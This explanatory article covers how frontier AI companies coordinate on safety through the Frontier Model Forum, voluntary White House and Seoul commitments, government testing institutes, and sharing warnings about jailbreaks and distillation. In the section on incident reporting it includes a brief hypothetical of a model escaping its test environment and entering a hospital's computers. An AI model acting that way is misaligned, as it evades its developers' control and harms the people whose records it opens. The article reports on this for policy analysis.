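# How frontier AI developers coordinate on safety through industry bodies and government partnerships

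## Why competing AI developers coordinate on safety

Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, researchers and computing power, but they also cooperate on safety. They warn each other about attacks on their models, work on common methods for judging whether a model is dangerous, let government institutes test models before release, and make joint public promises. Governments have mostly asked for this cooperation rather than required it, so companies that take part presumably expect to benefit, or at least not to lose.

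A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards it must apply if its models have certain dangerous capabilities. For example, a framework might require that a model able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon be released only with filters that block that help. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep. Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model by an outside party, here usually a government institute, before the public can use it.

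### The pull towards releasing first

In most industries, companies have an incentive to make safe products because buyers avoid dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that these forces are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a large neural network for faults, and even its developer can do so only partly. Much of the possible harm falls on people who never bought the product, so the company does not pay for it. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make safety failures expensive for drug makers.

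Competition adds to the problem because a company that cuts its testing to move faster gets ahead of its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Developers know this, and OpenAI wrote in its charter that it feared the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this passage in arguing for joint safety research.

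This two-company game, with invented numbers, illustrates the mechanism. Companies A and B each have a new model that still needs some safety work. Each must choose whether to delay its release until the work is done or release now, without knowing what the other will do. In each pair of numbers, A's comes first, and higher is better.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
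| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delays, A gets 3 by delaying and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by delaying and 1 by releasing. A therefore does better by one point if it releases, whatever B does. B has the same payoffs, so both release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both delayed. Askell and colleagues call this kind of situation a collective action problem.

Trusting developer B to delay is not enough to make developer A delay too, so someone has to change the payoffs. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will delay. Delaying is then worth 3p to A, and releasing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Releasing is worth one point more for every value of p, so A releases even when it is certain that B will delay.

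### How a warning, a rule or a test changes the choice

Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation more likely: more confidence that the other side will cooperate, a larger gain when both do, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller gain for one that exploits the other's restraint, and a larger loss when neither cooperates. The usual tools of safety coordination affect at least one of these conditions.

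Suppose B finds a way to break a model's safeguards, sees that it probably works on A's model too, and warns A. Both now know that a company releasing an unrepaired model will lose two points through lost customers and lawsuits. The payoff for releasing alone falls from 4 to 2, and the payoff for releasing together falls from 1 to −1, so delaying becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. This works only if the company releasing the model bears the loss itself, because the warning doesn't change A's payoffs if all the harm falls on strangers.

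A common rule with a penalty changes the payoffs in the same way. In this game, any penalty above one point makes both companies wait, while a smaller one does not change their choice.

An outside test can instead make A's best choice depend on B's. Suppose large customers prefer a model that outsiders have tested, but will buy an untested one if nothing else is on sale. Releasing alone is then worth 2 instead of 4, and the other numbers in the table stay the same. A now does best by copying B, because delaying earns it 3 rather than 2 when B delays, and releasing earns it 1 rather than 0 when B releases. If A thinks B will delay with probability p, delaying is better for A when 3p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/2. A tester who can confirm that B has held its model back therefore gives A the information it needs.

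Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about how much AI companies' interests conflict, doing safety research together, opening development to suitable oversight, and rewarding high standards or punishing low ones.

### Where the game misleads

AI developers compete again with each new model, so a company that stops cooperating in one round can expect its rivals to respond in the next. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-shot games make the problem look worse than it is, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. Public reputation and liability also reduce what a company gains from a careless release. The advantage of being first may be small too, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. But if AI progress becomes very fast, a single lead could decide the competition, which would put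 companies back in something close to a one-shot game.

Companies also decide how much testing to do, not just whether to delay or release a model. Some underinvest in safety without realising it. Rivals often cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promises, so they have little basis for deciding how to respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a standstill to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the better of the two firms' models is above the threshold, there is some risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, a pattern from which neither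 firm gains by departing alone. When the danger is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the firms slow development to let safety catch up. In a middle range, both are equilibria. Talks between companies could probably achieve the most in this range, because a firm that expects the other to pace itself benefits from doing the same, even without a penalty for racing.

For two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold, the comparison comes down to one inequality. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. Racing side by side, both firms' profits grow at α − β. Keeping pace with safety, they grow at g(α − β). Pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when

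effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where the effective hazard is a single constant rate of disaster that summarises the danger of racing. The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing. If racing would raise profits by 10% a year and safety moves at half of full speed, the firms together prefer pacing once the effective hazard reaches 5% a year.

When one firm is ahead in the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, the follower always runs at full speed, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold until safety or the rival catches up. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. The model calls for caution because it assumes that firms know how dangerous the technology is, which no real developer does, and that they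 cannot speed up safety progress, although real developers do a good deal of safety research themselves.

Experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched 338 participants in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' risk preferences did not predict unsafe choices. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent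 had done so. Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead was significantly associated with fewer unsafe choices in one of the two fullest statistical models (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The participants were playing a game with a private risk, so the results are weak evidence about companies facing a shared one, but they are consistent with the idea that restraint depends on seeing restraint in others.

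The game also includes only the two companies' interests. A price war is a collective action problem for sellers but benefits buyers, so the fact that rivals would be better off cooperating is not a reason to let them. Askell and colleagues argue for cooperation because unsafe releases hurt the public as well as the companies. They want companies to cooperate on the level of safety while still competing on research. Even a good safety rule can favour established companies. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all supported outside testing. Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that critics feared the rules would entrench the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff that certification requires.

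### Three channels

Coordination between developers runs from company to company, from company to government, and through promises that companies make jointly in public.

AI companies mostly share warnings and methods with each other. The main body for this is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information on weaknesses in models, threats against models, and what the FMF calls "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

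A company that works with a government typically gives it access to a model and receives findings about that model. The two main institutes here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that their pre-deployment tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These fixes are a real benefit, but they are not evidence that a test has made a company delay a release.

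Joint public promises come closest to the common rule in the game, but they carry no penalty. A company that breaks one risks its reputation, and how much it risks depends on how specific the promise's wording was.

### From the White House to Seoul, 2023–2024

On 21 July 2023 President Biden's White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, preserves the announcement, and the full list is in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies undertook to:

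1. test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, using outside experts as well as their own staff (red-teaming);
2. work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
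5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on harms to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody could enforce them, as VentureBeat noted in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*. Promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It is somewhat unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of a model's release. If it means the release date, those promises did not cover a new model that only matched a rival's best.

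The second commitment included a promise to set up or join a forum for shared standards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the FMF with a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from the forum. They also found a larger gap in the commitments, which did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could find and report a danger and still release the model. Eight more companies joined the commitments in September 2023, also voluntarily, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

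In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. Britain also set up an institute that GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first publicly backed AI safety institute. Four developers agreed to open their systems to pre-deployment testing, but three had yet to give the promised access by the following April, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

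At the next summit, in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed on 21 May 2024 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which addressed the gap Ee and O'Brien had found. The signatories included most of the large American developers, along with Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. The company would use it to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how its safeguards would keep risk below them. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model. More organisations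 had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

This is much firmer than the White House text, since a test result can now lead to a decision. But the company sets the threshold, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below it. It may also change its approach if it explains the change publicly. A rival deciding whether to hold back can compare the company's behaviour with a published standard, but has no assurance that the standard won't change.

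### From "safety" to "security" and "innovation", 2025

Both governments renamed their institutes the next year, and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and excluded bias and freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change".

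The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, interpreted the new name as a shift from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

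CAISI's duties only partly confirm what he said. They still include voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, so companies could still work with the government. But the department also told CAISI to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI is now responsible for both finding dangers in American companies' models and defending those companies' interests abroad.

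## The Frontier Model Forum: members, money and powers

Six companies fund and govern the Frontier Model Forum (FMF): Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The FMF publishes guidance on how to judge and limit dangerous capabilities, manages a research fund, and runs a private channel through which members warn each other of threats. Its published rules give it no power to inspect or punish members.

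### From four founders to six members

In the July 2023 announcement on Google's blog, the four founding companies promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions. They also planned an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds to help guide strategy, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. Chris Meserole became executive director in October 2023 and still holds the post.

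Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said when it admitted them that both had to show they were working towards or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. Their entry closed most of the gap in membership that Ee and O'Brien had noticed in 2023, though Inflection never joined.

*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), given to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026, listed all six companies as members, but in August 2026 the text of the Frontier Model Forum's home page included only the four founders. The page has been updated since 2023, because it features a technical report from April 2025, and the news list in the Forum's *Publications* contains no announcement of a departure. Meta is therefore most likely still a member, and the home page probably shows only the founders.

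### A trade association that says it does not lobby

The FMF falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, chambers of commerce and other business leagues. Such organisations exist to promote their members' common business interests, and they may lobby much more freely than charities. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, however, the FMF provides public benefits related to AI safety and does not lobby.

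What this promise rules out depends on the definition of lobbying. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. He expected lawmakers to treat the FMF with caution but still use it, because the technology was so new that they would have to rely on the industry's expertise.

Some of the FMF's work would count as lobbying under Fagan's broad definition. It has sent five public comments to US government bodies, including one on the federal AI Action Plan. In his testimony, Meserole said he would not advocate specific policy measures, but he also advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels rather than create new ones. He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to tell each other. These recommendations would suit the FMF's members,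 though they may well be sound.

### Board and budget

An operating board oversees the director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* lists one board representative from each member company. The representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have titles in policy or global affairs. Microsoft sends its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sends a director from its cloud business. No one listed has a safety researcher's title. That makes sense for an organisation that explains frontier AI to governments, but it would be odd if the organisation had to judge a member's test results.

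In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum still promised a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society. It seems to have dropped that plan, since two years later its account of its governance mentioned only the director and the operating board.

The FMF is also small. Its operating revenue, which comes from members' fees, was $2 million in the 2024 fiscal year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies had paid equal shares of the 2025 figure, each would have paid $500,000. Siviq, a website that republishes the tax filings of American non-profits, reports that the FMF took in $2,001,096 in 2024 and spent $1,026,420, so it kept almost half. According to Siviq, its highest-paid officer earned the equivalent of 4.4% of revenue, which is about $88,000.

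Programmes made up 55% of spending in one of the two years and 61% in the other, and administration made up most of the rest. Even at the higher share, the FMF spent only about $630,000 on programmes in 2024. This is enough to convene experts and publish what they agree on, especially when member companies lend staff, but it would pay for little independent testing of six companies' models.

### Who can join, and who is outside

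A company has to meet these conditions, which come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*:

1. It must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
2. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks.
3. It must provide evidence that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their lifecycle, and that a review may lead it to delay or suspend deployment.
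4. It must provide evidence that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society.
5. It must commit to taking part in FMF workshops and activities.
6. It must commit to supporting the FMF's safety work financially for at least three years.

The third condition matters most for the race described earlier, because it concerns the decision to release a model. But a company can meet it by having a process that could delay a release, even if it has never delayed one.

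For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A model released today would have to beat everything that was widely available a year ago, but it could be well behind this month's best. The Forum made the definition broad so that more companies could contribute.

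No company has joined since May 2024. xAI and all Chinese developers remain outside the FMF. Mistral, Naver, Samsung, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are not members either, although they all signed the Seoul commitments. Meta is the only member that became known in AI for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The FMF announces admissions but not applications or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing company failed a membership condition or never applied.

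These absences limit what the FMF can do about competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is between FMF members. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak, a reproducible technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and suspects that it also works on xAI's model. Anthropic can still warn xAI, but the agreement doesn't cover the warning. If xAI never hears of the problem, it has no reason to hold its model back, and a member that delays a release to make repairs loses ground to xAI. A late warning is even less useful for open-weight models, because the developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

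Chinese companies have a further reason to stay away. The forum that might warn them about a dangerous weakness is also where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information about adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model against the rival's terms of service. Their main concern is Chinese competitors, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report in the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies have a safety reason to share this information, since a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, as Meserole told Congress. They also have a commercial reason, as US officials estimate that the practice costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person familiar with the findings.

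### How the FMF produces its guidance

The Frontier Model Forum's three mandates are to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It organises its technical work into workstreams. Its annual report for 2024–25 described four, and its *Updates* showed a fifth, on nuclear risks, by June 2026.

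- **AI-Bio** deals with models that could help someone develop or spread a pathogen. It has published guidance on tests, on the level of capability that should prompt further assessment or stronger safeguards, and on ways of preventing misuse.
- **AI-Cyber** covers both attack and defence. Its subjects have included the use of AI by defenders and the management of advanced cyber risks. The FMF has also released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.
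- **AI-Nuclear** is the newest workstream. The FMF published a research update on nuclear security in January 2026.
- **AI Security** is about protecting the models themselves and the systems on which companies train and run them. The FMF set out a baseline of current practice in July 2024 and turned to AI agents in June 2026.
- **Frontier Frameworks** helps companies write and apply their frontier safety frameworks. It produced technical reports in 2025 on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors.

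The biology workstream shows most clearly how the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) produces its documents. According to the FMF, biosafety experts from inside and outside the organisation hold bi-monthly meetings on threat models (accounts of how someone could cause harm), evaluations, thresholds and safeguards. The FMF drew on these discussions for three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One brief sorted the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, those they should share only within trusted expert networks, and those they should keep private. The categories reflected "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms". By May 2025 the FMF described an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold for biological risk.

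The FMF first published short issue briefs on safety frameworks, then longer technical reports on how to put the ideas into practice. The annual report does not mention a vote on any of these documents or a way for members to record disagreement.

A process like this probably cannot go much further than all six companies will accept, and the wording is correspondingly cautious. Of the 18 issue briefs that the FMF had published by September 2026, eight have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in the title. This may simply reflect how new the field is. But the membership conditions don't oblige companies to follow the guidance, and it would be hard to say what counts as violating a preliminary taxonomy.

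### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF's main contribution to research is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million initiative begun in late 2023. The four founding companies support it, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. Amazon and Meta are not listed as supporters. The annual report does not list how much each donor paid.

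At first an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund. The first round of grants, which started in April 2024, gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the FMF took over managing the fund. In November 2025 the FMF awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. The average grant rose from about $333,000 to over $470,000.

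The two rounds add up to a little over $9.2 million. The FMF puts its total at more than $10 million, perhaps because it also counts grants it made directly. It plans to spend the rest of the fund on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

The best-documented result is the Virology Capabilities Test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It has 322 questions, many of them built around original photographs and microscope images, about what to do when a virus experiment goes wrong. Laboratory work depends on this kind of troubleshooting, which textbooks cover poorly, so a model that does well on the test could be of real help to a scientist, or to someone trying to make a weapon. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps of a bacterial attack, so that developers can see at which step a model would help most. At the time of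 the annual report, Nemesys had not yet released the prompts, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

The change of manager has made the fund less independent. Meridian stood between the companies and the researchers who test their models. Now an organisation that those companies govern awards the grants, and its annual report does not explain how it chose the recipients in 2025. The companies have not necessarily steered the money towards questions that are harmless to them. SecureBio's test, for example, could embarrass any of them, and regulators and academic researchers can use it too.

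### What the FMF cannot do

A company must provide evidence of its safety record to join, but the membership conditions do not mention inspections, later checks, penalties or a procedure for expulsion. The FMF's bylaws may allow members to remove another member, as associations' bylaws commonly do, but the FMF has never announced a removal or suspension.

If OpenAI released a model without the safeguards its own framework requires, FMF staff would have no published right to see the test results. Meserole could raise the matter with the board, but OpenAI has a seat on it. The other five companies might welcome a rival's embarrassment, but each would have to consider that the same procedure could be used against it next. If they expelled OpenAI, the FMF would lose a sixth of its fees, assuming members pay equal shares, and the remaining members would lose OpenAI's warnings about jailbreaks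 and attacks.

That last drawback is a serious argument for leaving the FMF without such powers. Companies probably admit weaknesses more readily to an organisation that cannot punish them for it. The FMF sees its own job in a similar way. Meserole told Congress that he joined because more powerful models would require "trusted and credible channels" for passing information from the industry to the public and policymakers. By that standard, the FMF is not failing at its job because it lacks enforcement powers.

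The founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced a body "focused on ensuring safe and responsible development of frontier AI models" and made a safety record a condition of entry. Membership therefore looks like an endorsement, but for Amazon and Meta it rests on evidence from 2024, which the FMF has no stated duty to check again.

Three of the members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a separate organisation to set standards. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), which described it as modelled on the self-regulator for American brokers and investment firms. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies intend to start without government oversight. All three already sit on the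 FMF's board, so their decision to build a separate body suggests that they do not see the FMF as the place for binding rules.

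## How warnings pass between companies and to governments

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has little power over its members, but it can pass warnings between them. Governments need some of these warnings too, because AI companies cannot replace a country's encryption or secure its public services on their own. The companies have had a formal channel for warning each other since March 2025, but warnings to governments have gone through other channels.

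### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed the agreement, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published on 28 March 2025. The FMF had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they would need. It also tried the idea on material that members were publishing anyway, by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports. This was an easy trial, since a company that publishes a weakness gives up little by also telling its rivals. The agreement is meant for information that a company might otherwise keep to itself.

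It covers three kinds of information, which the following examples illustrate:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in models. A company might pass on a jailbreak that makes its model give instructions for a cyberattack.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. A company might pass on the internet addresses that a group of hackers has been using.
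- Capabilities of concern. A company might warn that its newest model can carry out most of a cyberattack without human help, so that the others test their own models for the same ability.

Warnings about capabilities of concern are probably the hardest to share, because they show rivals how far the sender's research has got. A jailbreak report reveals only a fault. But capability warnings are the most important kind for deciding whether to delay a release, because safeguards have to be ready before the model is released.

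The agreement tries to reduce the commercial risk by limiting what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of 12 May 2026, lists nine permitted uses:

1. detecting threats;
2. developing models safely, for example by creating training data that closes a known safety gap;
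3. preparing for incidents;
4. evaluating models;
5. improving safeguards;
6. doing safety research;
7. writing internal safety policies;
8. monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access;
9. finding and repairing weaknesses in the recipient's own systems.

If Google sends OpenAI a collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI is allowed to train its model to refuse them, add them to its tests and look for users who try them, but not to study them for clues to how Google builds its products. A rule like this is hard to enforce because the same researchers may work on both safety and capabilities, and they can't choose to forget what they have read.

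The nine permitted uses do not include telling a government. Suppose Anthropic told the other members that one of its unreleased models could help design a pathogen. They could test their own models for the same ability, but nothing on the list clearly allows them to alert the authorities. Anthropic could presumably alert them itself, since the limits apply to recipients.

The FMF has not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know how soon a company should pass on a warning, whether it may withhold one from a particular rival, or what happens to a recipient that misuses the information. Sharing is voluntary, so a signatory that never shares anything does not obviously violate the agreement.

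### What the companies shared in the first year

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) first reported results on 16 February 2026, in a progress update titled *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this information had supported their efforts to make models safer.

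The FMF also used the exchange to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus enters human cells could come from a medical student or from someone planning an attack. A model that refused every such question would be of little use to biologists. But if companies refuse different requests, an attacker can go to the most permissive model. Shared test data would let companies see where their models differ. As of February, the FMF planned to say more about these resources later in the year.

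The update does not include the number of warnings, an example of a repair or how long warnings took to arrive. Its description could fit either a single shared database or a hundred urgent calls. In May the Frontier Model Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without describing one. Companies have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until everyone affected has dealt with it, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a repair without helping an attacker.

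It is also unclear how much the companies have told each other about capabilities of concern. The FMF reported that they had shared "the covered information", which could mean all three categories, but vulnerabilities and jailbreaks belong to the first. The work on dual-use prompts may have drawn on findings about what models can do in biology and cybersecurity, but there is no public evidence that one member has warned another about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

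In February the FMF planned to test sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this, and on "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Almost three years earlier, its founders had asked it to build channels to governments.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A warning between companies is different from a report to a regulator, and the May 2026 brief is mostly about keeping them apart. The Frontier Model Forum compares three activities:

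| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
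| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and affected parties |

Suppose a developer notices during a test that its model has tried to leave the test environment. Telling other developers is information sharing. If the model later gets out and enters a hospital's computers, the developer may have to tell an authority, which is incident reporting. Stopping the model and helping the hospital is incident response. The hospital appears only in the last column of the table, so a company could warn its competitors and notify its regulator without telling the people whose records the model opened.

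The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has a role in only one of these activities. At a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) workshop on 14 May 2026, the FMF stated in its slides that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

It does recommend that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, with input from the companies that will have to report them, and set deadlines long enough for proper analysis. It also warns against rules under which joining an information exchange would trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. These are reasonable points, but they come from an organisation that the reporting companies fund, and each would lighten those companies' obligations. Governments can address the concern about deadlines simply by requiring a short notice at once and a full analysis later, since an authority doesn't need to know the cause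 of an intrusion before it can warn the victim.

The FMF thinks voluntary sharing usually suits near misses better than formal reports, since many minor reports could hide the serious ones. But its own channel has been open only to companies, so under this arrangement a government would learn of a near miss only if a developer chose to tell it. That is one reason why the call for incident reports by the Super Intelligence Force, the US interagency group announced in October 2026, matters.

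### Distillation, where safety and revenue point the same way

The best-known use of the FMF's channel concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) first reported this use on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment, according to the report's full text in the Hindustan Times.

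Distilling a large model takes many questions and answers, so a developer can look for unusually large volumes of requests and close the accounts behind them. A distiller that loses access to one company's model can then move to another's, or divide its requests among several companies so that no single company sees a suspicious volume. Companies that share information about these accounts are more likely to recognise the same customer. Security firms have long shared information about attackers for the same reason.

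The American companies had been complaining about distillation for some time. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek after it released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. As of April, the companies had not shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

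Commentators disagreed about the motive. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the exchange as a defence of the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai referred to "so-called" adversarial distillation and noted that Anthropic had used the issue to argue for American controls on chip exports to China. The companies probably also fear copies without safeguards. Blocking a distiller serves both motives, so the exchange cannot show which is stronger.

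Companies' willingness to share warnings about distillation is weak evidence that they will share other warnings. A Chinese copy of OpenAI's model would compete with Anthropic's model too, so each company protects its own sales by helping the other catch the distiller. By contrast, a jailbreak warning helps a rival repair its product, and a warning about a capability of concern may give away a competitive lead. Companies that readily cooperate against an outside competitor may still withhold warnings when only the public would gain.

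It is also unclear how the March 2025 agreement applies to distillation. An organised attempt to copy a model in breach of its owner's terms of service could count as a threat under the agreement, but recipients may use the information they receive only for safety and security. If OpenAI closed an account because Anthropic had linked it to a Chinese competitor, the decision would serve both safety and commercial interests. People familiar with the exchange told Bloomberg that doubts about competition law had limited it.

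The US government later issued its own warning. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on what NSA (2026) called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as MeriTalk reported, and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 at the latest. The targets included xAI's Grok and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because the advisory was public, it could reach xAI, which is not part of the private agreement.

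### The intrusions of 2026

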